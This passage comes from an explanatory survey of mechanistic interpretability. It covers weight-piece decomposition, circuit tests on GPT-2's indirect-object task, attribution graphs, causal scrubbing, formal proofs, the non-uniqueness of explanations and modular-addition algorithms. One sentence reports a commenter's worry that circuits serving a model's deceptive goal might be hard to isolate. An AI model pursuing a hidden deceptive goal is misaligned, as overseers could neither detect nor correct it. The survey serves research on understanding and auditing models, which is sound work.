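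Weight pieces also seem to avoid the feature splitting that affects dictionaries. When the team increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all the extra latents they were given. (The count of pieces in use is based on a different threshold from the 10,000 above.)

In a second test, 57% of the latents in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of weight pieces. The 2.7% figure is weaker evidence, because pieces from separate runs often don't match at all. Between runs that differed only in random seed, a piece's write direction had an average overlap of 0.48 with its closest counterpart, and its read direction 0.52. For transcoders trained in the usual way, the average overlap was 0.61 or 0.81, depending on the type. So although the number of pieces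 is stable, the pieces are less reproducible than ordinary transcoder latents.

### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, although several heads can share a computation. Each head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones to determine where to attend. The matrices that produce queries and keys cover all the heads in a layer, so a single piece of a decomposed matrix can also cover all of them.

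In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece are important on nearly every token. Together they direct several heads' attention to the most recent tokens. Ablating this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while ablating any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. Because the mechanism is spread across several heads, a researcher who studied only the head that attends most strongly to the previous token would have missed part of it.

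Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually matters only when a key piece has responded to an earlier "it" or "there", as in "it is" or "there seems". The mechanism is crude, since it can connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence. But unlike a list of activations, the two pieces explain why removing the query piece makes little difference in "she is", where it also responds strongly to "is" but has no matching key.

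### The princess and the bracket

To trace whole computations, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that would preserve one prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six pieces, the probability rose to 0.895. The pieces formed two paths, one carrying the information that "princess" is female and the other marking "lost" as a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow.

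The six pieces can produce "her" by themselves, but they leave out much of the computation that normally produces it, including whatever suppresses other answers. Adversarial changes to the other, supposedly irrelevant pieces reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

When the search's result had to withstand adversarial changes, the search kept 150 pieces. Even then, the probability could fall to 0.443, so those pieces were still missing something. For "The prince lost", the search kept 160 pieces, 95 of which had appeared at the same positions for the princess prompt. Running the princess prompt with only the six main pieces from the prince prompt produced "his". The model may predict a male pronoun by default.

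In the other case study, the model has to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". The search kept 158 pieces, many of them specialized for brackets and other paired symbols. Attention in several layers carries information about the opening bracket forward, and two MLP pieces then promote ">" specifically. Ablating both reduced the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and made other closing symbols more likely, so the model still predicted a closing symbol but no longer reliably picked the right one.

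In this case, a simple test would have wrongly suggested that the second layer's attention was irrelevant. When the team kept only the important pieces and switched everything else off, ablating that layer's attention pieces left the probability of ">" near 1. The same ablation in the full model reduced the probability to 0.015. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published methods for finding circuits share this test's weakness.

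### Editing the weights by hand

If a piece is a mechanism, researchers should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that favors the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

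The team compared the hand edit with LoRA, an ordinary finetuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. When trained on 947 examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the hand edit, but with only ten it did better on text near the emoticons and worse elsewhere. The team acknowledges that it chose a task for which the model had unusually specialized pieces.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a follow-up on the same model, gives a better test of prediction. It tried to remove the model's German while preserving its English. It first adjusted the strengths of 16 pieces, which often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too. Most of the pieces had labels about foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone. Adjusting just that piece removed German and left French and Spanish almost untouched.

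The edit still made the model worse at Italian, and a closer look suggested that the piece was not purely German. The labels correctly showed which pieces to leave alone, but the label on the remaining piece was too narrow. The edit needed only about four tokens of German training text, compared with 32 for LoRA, but according to the post, the decomposition and its labels had already used much more German text.

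### Are these the network's real parts?

Weight pieces have one clear advantage over dictionaries as an account of a network's parts, because any combination of them is a set of weights the original network could have had. A transcoder, by contrast, is a different kind of function from the layer it replaces, often much wider, and may be able to compute things the layer cannot. Weight pieces also include a read direction and a write direction, so they describe an operation as well as a representation.

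They don't make features unnecessary, though. Someone who knows a piece's read direction still has to find out what that direction represents, which Bushnaq and colleagues do by looking at the text where the piece matters. The choice of pieces also depends on the data, so decomposing the weights doesn't give an account that is independent of the inputs. In the small matrix above, whether a and b occur together determines which split is better, even though the weights are the same.

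The method also assumes, as Bushnaq and colleagues openly say, that the network is modular, with different parts doing different things on different inputs. A commenter on the forum post for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worries that the most important circuits may not be so selective. If a model were pursuing a deceptive goal, for example, the circuits involved might be active on a large share of tokens. A respondent concedes that the method might not yet separate two circuits that are both in use nearly all the time.

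The causal importance function is another weak point. By its published dimensions, it has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps explain. It also reads the whole text, including tokens after the one it is scoring. Researchers can test its scores by removing pieces, but the scores don't explain why a piece matters on one input and not on another. To know which pieces will matter on a new input, they have to run this second network, which nobody has interpreted, or remove pieces and measure the effect.

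There is also no settled measure of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues call their penalties proxies and say they have no reason to think they chose the best ones. Some pieces in their decompositions still seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along the read direction or against it. The diagrams of the princess and bracket computations estimate how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but nobody could use them to calculate the output without running the model.

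The forum post describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but Bushnaq and colleagues have demonstrated it on a model that is tiny by current standards. A frontier model would need a larger importance function, and its circuits may overlap more or be active more often. The small model's results don't show whether the method would still find sparse, interpretable pieces in a frontier model.

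The researchers also raise a more basic doubt about whether networks have true mechanisms to find. Braun and colleagues write of finding a network's mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". Bushnaq and colleagues consider pieces that meet their conditions strong candidates for the true mechanisms, but add that one must first "accept philosophically" that networks other than toy models have them. Researchers could check the method on toy models because they knew the right answer. In a language model they can only check whether the pieces meet the conditions, and the weak agreement between seeds gives no sign that only one decomposition does.

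Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a space of equally good decompositions, each faithful to how the network computes. A realist could blame the training procedure for this, as with dictionaries. But if several decompositions meet every condition equally well, a better search won't reveal which one is correct.

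## Circuits, and when a circuit explanation is complete

Six pieces of a small language model's weights were enough to make it complete "The princess lost" with "her", yet changing the supposedly irrelevant pieces could still ruin the prediction. A circuit built from any kind of unit may reproduce a behavior even though the full network also relies on parts outside the circuit, so researchers need a way to tell whether a circuit includes everything that matters.

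### How GPT-2 picks a name

The best-known tests are in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names so far, cross out any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left.

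GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues measured the gap by the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. The average was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

To find the parts responsible, they worked backward from the output using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced what one attention head sent directly to a later component with what the head would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that connection mattered. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads this way and sorted them into seven classes.

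| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Send a similar signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
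| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues also tested what many of these heads do. For example, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, and that the position matters more.

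When the team ablated all the name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. This happened because backup heads, which do not normally copy the name, began to do so.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model M, and let F(C) be that of the circuit C when everything outside it is held at its average over sentences with three unrelated names. For a set K of the circuit's parts, let C∖K be the circuit with those parts held at their averages too, and let M∖K be the full model with only those parts held at their averages.

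- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's parts.
- Minimality: for every part v, there should be some K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Suppose a model has two separate paths, either of which can produce a logit difference of 4 by itself, and using both adds nothing. A circuit that contains only one path is perfectly faithful, since its logit difference and the model's are both 4. But it fails the completeness test, because if K is that whole path, removing K from both lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0 while the model's stays at 4. The minimality test also uses a set K because, in a circuit with both paths, removing a part of one path has no effect until the other path is gone.

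The indirect-object circuit does well on faithfulness. Its logit difference in favor of the right name is 87% of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. It also passes the minimality test, although some heads account for as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness is harder to check. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* notes that it involves a search through possible circuits. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close. They then built subsets one part at a time to make the gap as wide as possible, and it reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team usually could not say what the heads had in common.

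They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, even though it left out heads they knew were involved. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. A researcher who chose between the two circuits by faithfulness alone would have picked the worse account of the model.

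All three tests also apply only to the parts and sentences under study. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running normally and did not explain them, though ablating every MLP layer after the first destroys the behavior. They did use the circuit to find a weakness in the model. Because the circuit works by detecting repeated names, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary", so that both names were repeated. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time. The researchers admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, and that they do not fully understand how the heads behave on the altered sentences.

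### Attribution graphs

An attention head can do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit of whole heads is a coarse description. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead build circuits from the latents of a sparse dictionary. They train a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They then substitute these latents for all the MLP layers to get a "replacement model".

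The replacement model is only a rough substitute for the original. The largest one, with 10 million latents, gave the same top answer as an 18-layer model half the time when tested on tokens that the 18-layer model had predicted correctly but without much confidence.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the latents failed to reconstruct, and fix the attention patterns at the values the original model produced. These changes guarantee that the adjusted model's output exactly matches the original's on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

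These adjustments make the influence of one latent on another easy to calculate. For an earlier latent s and a later one t,

influence of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t),

and the total input to t is the sum of these influences, including those from error nodes and from the tokens themselves. If a "Texas" latent has a strength of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 3. If a "say a capital" latent contributes 2 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total is 4.5. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these influences. Even a short prompt can have millions of them, so the researchers keep only the parts that affect the output most. The result often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

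Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate latents that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming latents then both activate latents that promote "Austin". Another path runs from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association.

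The team checked this by changing the original model's activations. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the "say a capital" group mostly unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the groups and labels before seeing these results, which makes the success more convincing.

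The Dallas prompt is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, what they describe is a small part of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues give several examples of failure:

- After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to it, because the attention patterns are fixed.
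- In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph skips the step in which the model picks out 1945 as the correct answer, for the same reason.
- In a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what led the model to refuse.
- A latent that stays off can matter too, for example if the model answers because something has suppressed its "can't answer" latents. By default, the graph shows only active latents.

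The share of influence that passes through error nodes is one measure of how much a graph leaves out. For one example prompt, latents and tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence. Only 61% of the influence from the prompt to the output avoided error nodes entirely. Ameisen and colleagues call the 80% a completeness score, but unlike Wang and colleagues' completeness, it is calculated without removing parts of the circuit.

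They also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of ablation. The predicted influence between two latents had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier one. One layer after a change, the adjusted replacement model and the original responded in similar directions, with an overlap of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over later layers. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open library for making and testing such graphs, works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, so other researchers can repeat these checks on models whose weights are public.

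### Testing what each part means

Researchers can identify the right heads or latents in a circuit but misdescribe what those parts do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the description as well as the list of parts. Researchers state what information each part carries, then replace its activation with one from a different input that should carry the same information. If the description is right, the model should perform as well as before.

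Suppose we hypothesize that the duplicate token heads pass later heads only the position where the repeated name first appeared. Then if we replace their output with their output from a sentence that has different names in the same positions, the model's prediction should stay the same. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment much like this on the duplicate token and induction heads together. Changing the names while keeping the positions had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the position signal had at least 88% of that effect. Full causal scrubbing makes every replacement the hypothesis allows, throughout the network at once.

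A vague hypothesis can pass this test too easily. If a researcher claims that a part carries all the information in the input, the only permitted replacement is the original activation, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes. A good score is informative only if the hypothesis allows many replacements.

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, also requires the network's output to change when the proposed algorithm's output would. Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One possible algorithm computes two intermediate values:

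A = at least one input is 1

B = both inputs are 1

output = A and not B

For the input (1, 1), A and B are both true, so the output is 0. For (0, 0), both are false, and the output is also 0. But if we keep A from (1, 1) and take B from (0, 0), the algorithm outputs 1. To test the network, we run it on (1, 1), copy in the activations that supposedly represent B from its run on (0, 0), and check whether it also outputs 1. Copying an entire activation from one run to the other would not produce a 1, because neither input normally does. The share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree is called interchange intervention accuracy.

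### Proofs about small networks

All these tests use a sample of inputs, and the network could behave differently on others. Compact proofs remove that uncertainty by using an explanation to prove a guarantee that covers all inputs. In 2024 Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on small one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers.

Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running the model on all of them would prove its accuracy but wouldn't explain how it works. Suppose the explanation is that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof could check how strongly the model prefers one number to another for each of 4,096 pairs, check the copying for each of 64 numbers, and assume the worst about everything else. If the correct answer still scores highest, the proof covers all the inputs with much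 less computation. If the explanation misses something important, the worst-case assumptions become too pessimistic and the guaranteed accuracy falls.

Using an explanation to prove how accurate a model is tests the explanation by two measures, the length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 models trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was that many small errors with no apparent structure added up. Each may be harmless on average, but a proof based on the worst case for all of them can guarantee almost nothing. The method also needs an exact statement of the right answer for every input, which exists for this task but not for most of what a language model does.

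Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the output of the network it came from. They join the circuit and the network into one network with a shared input, then use a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, to limit how far the two outputs can differ. The guarantee covers every input in a small neighborhood of the images they start from, tested or not.

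They compared these circuits with ones from an ordinary search, which checks only sampled images. The circuits are made up of neurons for the handwritten digits and of filters (small image detectors) for the rest.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that hold throughout the neighborhood | Parts in an ordinary circuit | Parts in a proved circuit | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
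| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 46.5% | 16 | 19 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 13 | 16 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 29 | 30 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 6 | 7 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second on average but usually produced a circuit that failed on some nearby input. The circuits with proofs were only slightly larger. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit still works when the activations outside it vary over a range, instead of being fixed at zero or an average.

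These are small image classifiers, most of them standard test cases from an annual verification competition. Verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only whether two outputs agree near particular images, so it does not show what any part of the circuit means.

### Many explanations for one network

Even a perfect score does not show that an explanation is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in total.

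They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. So the stricter causal test did not determine which algorithm the network used or where it was implemented.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but still left more than one.

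Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so testing a circuit on them rules out few explanations. A language model's inputs are far more varied and could rule out many more, but the model also has far more parts to combine. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone.

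Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about causal abstraction. If researchers may use any function to match activations with an algorithm's variables, then under fairly mild assumptions almost any algorithm fits any network, because the function can perform the algorithm's computation itself. As long as the network keeps different inputs distinguishable, the function can identify the input from the activation and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can supply an activation that leads the network to the required output.

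In an experiment on the indirect-object task, a flexible enough matching function gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. Since these models cannot do the task, the algorithm was in the matching function rather than the network.

Circuit scores can also rank explanations wrongly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits with the same number of parts. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how many right answers it gave on new prompts. On most tasks, the right answer was the model's own top answer. On a task that involves comparing years, any year later than the starting one counted. Among circuits that four automated methods found in language models, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gave fewer right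 answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

These measures will inevitably disagree in some cases. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%. A circuit that gives them 49% and 51% nearly matches the model's probabilities but has a different top answer, while one that gives them 90% and 10% has the same top answer but very different probabilities. Neither measure shows directly which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism.

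Geng and colleagues also found wrong rankings that close calls like this do not explain. They edited a known circuit for comparing years and compared pairs of edited versions. The worse version scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced the missing signals with ones from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they replaced them with zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit gave a late enough year about 26 percentage points less often than the other. The problem seems to be that the remaining parts receive inputs unlike those they get in the full model, so a circuit can score well because it handles the unusual inputs. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 cases selected because the wrong ranking persisted.

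### Ruling out bad explanations

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to restrict the matching function. A function that can only rotate the activations and pick out a few directions can do little of the algorithm's computation itself. But the result then depends on whether the network stores its variables along such directions. The small recurrent networks that encoded a token's position in the size of its representation would fail a test for a separate subspace for each position, even though they stored the sequence. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that an audit of an explanation must also examine such assumptions.

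They also recommend null baselines, such as the random networks that researchers have used to check dictionaries. The flexible matching function in Sutter and colleagues' experiment would fail this check. Researchers can use a null baseline to detect an uninformative method, but not to choose between two explanations that both do much better on the trained network than on the random one.

Another reply is to prefer the explanation that gives the shortest total description of the network. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, divide that length into two parts:

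description of the network = explanation + corrections needed to recover the network from it

The first part measures complexity and the second measures what the explanation gets wrong. Researchers can check any explanation against the network's weights, so Gauderis and colleagues would set a limit on the error and then look for the simplest explanation within it. They also apply the limit to each component, so an explanation cannot pass just by getting the final output right. If the matching function counts as part of the explanation, hiding the whole algorithm in that function adds to the explanation's measured complexity.

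However, description length depends on the language of the description, and people may disagree about what is simple. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks. They ask whether we should reject an explanation because it uses one more neuron than another.

In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, the smallest circuit that explains a network's output leaves out most of what the network computes. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines six parts by XOR. One part equals x₂, two equal x₁, two equal x₁ XOR x₂, and one is always 0. Repeated values cancel, so the network outputs x₂. The smallest circuit is the single part that equals x₂. But a part that equals x₁ and a part that equals x₁ XOR x₂ also produce x₂ together, though neither does alone. There are four such pairs, so there are five circuits that produce the output and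 from which nothing can be removed.

Further work sometimes resolves apparent conflicts between explanations. Lan and colleagues describe a case in which two studies gave contradictory explanations of small networks trained on an algebra task, and a third, by Wu and colleagues (2025), found that both were partly right. Wu and colleagues also turned their combined explanation into a compact proof. For one version of the task, it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. A proof can therefore show that one explanation captures more of a network than another, even if it does not show that the better one is unique.

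### Training networks that are easier to check

Researchers can train networks that leave less room for rival explanations, instead of improving the tests. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed everything a model did not need for a simple task, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a Python string.

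The remaining circuits were often small enough to trace connection by connection. In the quotation-mark circuit, an early layer detects a quotation mark and its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the text. Researchers could check that the circuit worked with the rest of the network held at its average activations, and that the model failed without the circuit.

These models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. Making them larger improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

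*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the activations instead of the weights. Each MLP layer of its five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can fire on any given token. The model learned from simple children's stories. After a prompt about a hungry boy who goes looking for something, it predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons preserved 95% of that probability. In 14 of 15 other examples, 50 neurons or fewer preserved the same share, and the median was 12.

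These circuits are small, but they are not complete explanations. When Korznikov and colleagues removed the 11 neurons and left everything else, the model still gave "eat" a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons can partly produce the same answer. Each circuit also covers only one prompt, includes only MLP neurons, and does not explain the attention heads.

The model is also useful for checking other methods, because researchers know which neurons produced each MLP output. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of latents. The vectors that the neurons add to the stream had an average overlap of 0.71 with their closest match in the transcoder and 0.47 in the autoencoder. Neither dictionary recovered the vectors accurately, even though the layer's output was an exact sparse sum.

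Models like these show that training can produce circuits that people can inspect thoroughly. Ordinary models may not contain such circuits, though, because the restrictions may lead a network to solve a task differently. Gao and colleagues have some early results on connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one, which could help researchers check this.

### How complete a circuit needs to be

Barez and colleagues describe the field's standards as still evolving. No single test suits every use of a circuit. Someone who wants to change one behavior needs parts that reliably control it. Faithfulness and ablation tests are enough if they also cover the inputs where the change will apply and measure side effects on other behavior. For this use, it doesn't matter much if a second circuit would have worked equally well.

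To explain how a model performs a task, a circuit should meet three conditions. First, it should still match the model when researchers remove the same parts from both, including sets of parts chosen to expose a difference (the completeness test). Second, swapping the proposed intermediate values should change the output as the explanation predicts. The function that matches those values to the model's activations should be simple, and it should fail on random networks. Third, the results should hold for different ways of replacing the signals from removed parts. The indirect-object circuit is a good partial mechanism. It meets some of these conditions, but it fails the completeness test and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The Dallas graph is more limited because it covers only one prompt and takes the attention patterns as given.

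A guarantee requires a proof that covers every input in a stated set and limits the effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. The explanation need not be unique, because a valid proof holds even if a different explanation would give the same guarantee. So far, such proofs exist only for small networks and narrow properties.

Uniqueness matters most for the claim that a circuit is the mechanism a network uses. None of these standards can establish uniqueness alone, because rival explanations can pass the same test. Researchers have to look for rivals and find an intervention for which the explanations predict different results. If they find no such intervention, they can claim only what the remaining explanations have in common.

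## Marr's levels and descriptions above the circuit

People who disagree about which parts of a network matter may still agree about what the parts accomplish. For example, two researchers could argue over which attention heads belong in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit while agreeing that the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other name. The best theory of a network might describe it at this more abstract level and treat features and circuits as details.

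### Three questions about one system

The neuroscientist David Marr gave the standard account of such levels in his book *Vision*, published in 1982. He argued that understanding a system that processes information means answering three kinds of question:

- Computation: what does the system compute, and why is that the right thing to compute?
- Algorithm: how does it represent its inputs and outputs, and what steps lead from one to the other?
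- Implementation: what physical parts carry out those steps?

One of Marr's examples was a cash register. It adds prices because addition fits how people expect bills to work. The order of the items should make no difference to the total, and buying nothing should cost nothing. One algorithm for addition is to write the prices in decimal and add each column from the right, carrying where necessary. Either gears or transistors could carry out this algorithm.

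Explaining a system at one of Marr's levels leaves much open at the others. Someone could know that a cash register adds without knowing whether it works in decimal or binary, or measure every gear in it without noticing that one of them carries the tens. Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers.

### Addition on a circle

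*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) answered all three questions for a one-layer transformer. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112, adds them and gives the remainder after division by 113. This is clock arithmetic with 113 hours instead of 12. The network computes this because training rewarded correct remainders. Training also penalized large weights, which favored a general method over memorized answers.

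The algorithm is easier to follow on an ordinary clock. Each hour is 30° around the circle, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Adding the angles gives 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and its sine, and combines them with two trigonometric identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

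The coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3. The identities turn these into (0.87, 0.5), the coordinates of 1.

The network then gives each possible answer a score of cos(A + B − C), where C is the answer's angle. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbors, 12 and 2, score 0.87. To widen this gap, the network adds up scores from several circles with different step sizes. On a second circle with steps of 150°, an answer that is wrong by one hour scores −0.87. With both circles, the correct answer scores 2 and no wrong answer scores more than 1. The 113-hour network uses five circles.

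At the implementation level, the matrix that turns tokens into vectors supplies the sines and cosines. The attention heads and MLP neurons combine them, and the output weights compare the result with every possible answer. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single circle, and the network's accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five circles from the final scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

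The training run also showed that correct answers do not reveal the algorithm. The network trained on only 30% of the possible pairs and had memorized them after about 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circular method, while its performance on both the training pairs and the other pairs hardly changed. It lost the memorized answers and started solving pairs it had never seen only after that. A test on the training pairs would have shown the same correct answers before and after the algorithm changed.

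### Clocks and pizzas

Different networks can also solve the task in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method of adding angles the clock algorithm. In a similar transformer whose attention they had fixed at a constant value, they found what they call the pizza algorithm. It places the two numbers on a circle as before, but then takes the point halfway between them:

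midpoint = cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2))

The part in the second pair of parentheses depends only on the sum and determines which line through the center the midpoint lies on. The difference between the numbers affects only how far along that line the midpoint is. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 12 and 1 lies at 15°, close to the rim. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the same line, but only about a quarter of the way out. The midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 1 o'clock is also on this line. The network can therefore find the answer by computing which slice of the pizza contains the midpoint.

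The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Using several circles compensates for this. The pizza network got about a third of the problems right with one circle and 91% with three.

This weakness leaves a trace in the network's scores:

clock score = cos(A + B − C)

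pizza score = |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for 75%. The clock method has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. As the researchers strengthened the attention, networks switched from pizza to clock. About two-thirds of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy did not use clean circles, and the researchers left the methods of those networks for later work.

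Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the contrast between clock and pizza in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined whole groups of neurons instead of single ones. In the supposed clock network, the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network. The researchers conclude that a pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. A network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a doughnut-shaped surface, and the disc is a flattened version of it.

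In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had already argued that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm. Each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the sets share. They compare the networks to two programmers who write the same search procedure with different data structures. Their theory also predicts that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and measurements on clocks of many different sizes fitted that prediction.

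Whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. This matters for universality because networks could differ in their neurons, their circles and the way they combine numbers, yet share a more abstract description.

### How the task guides the search

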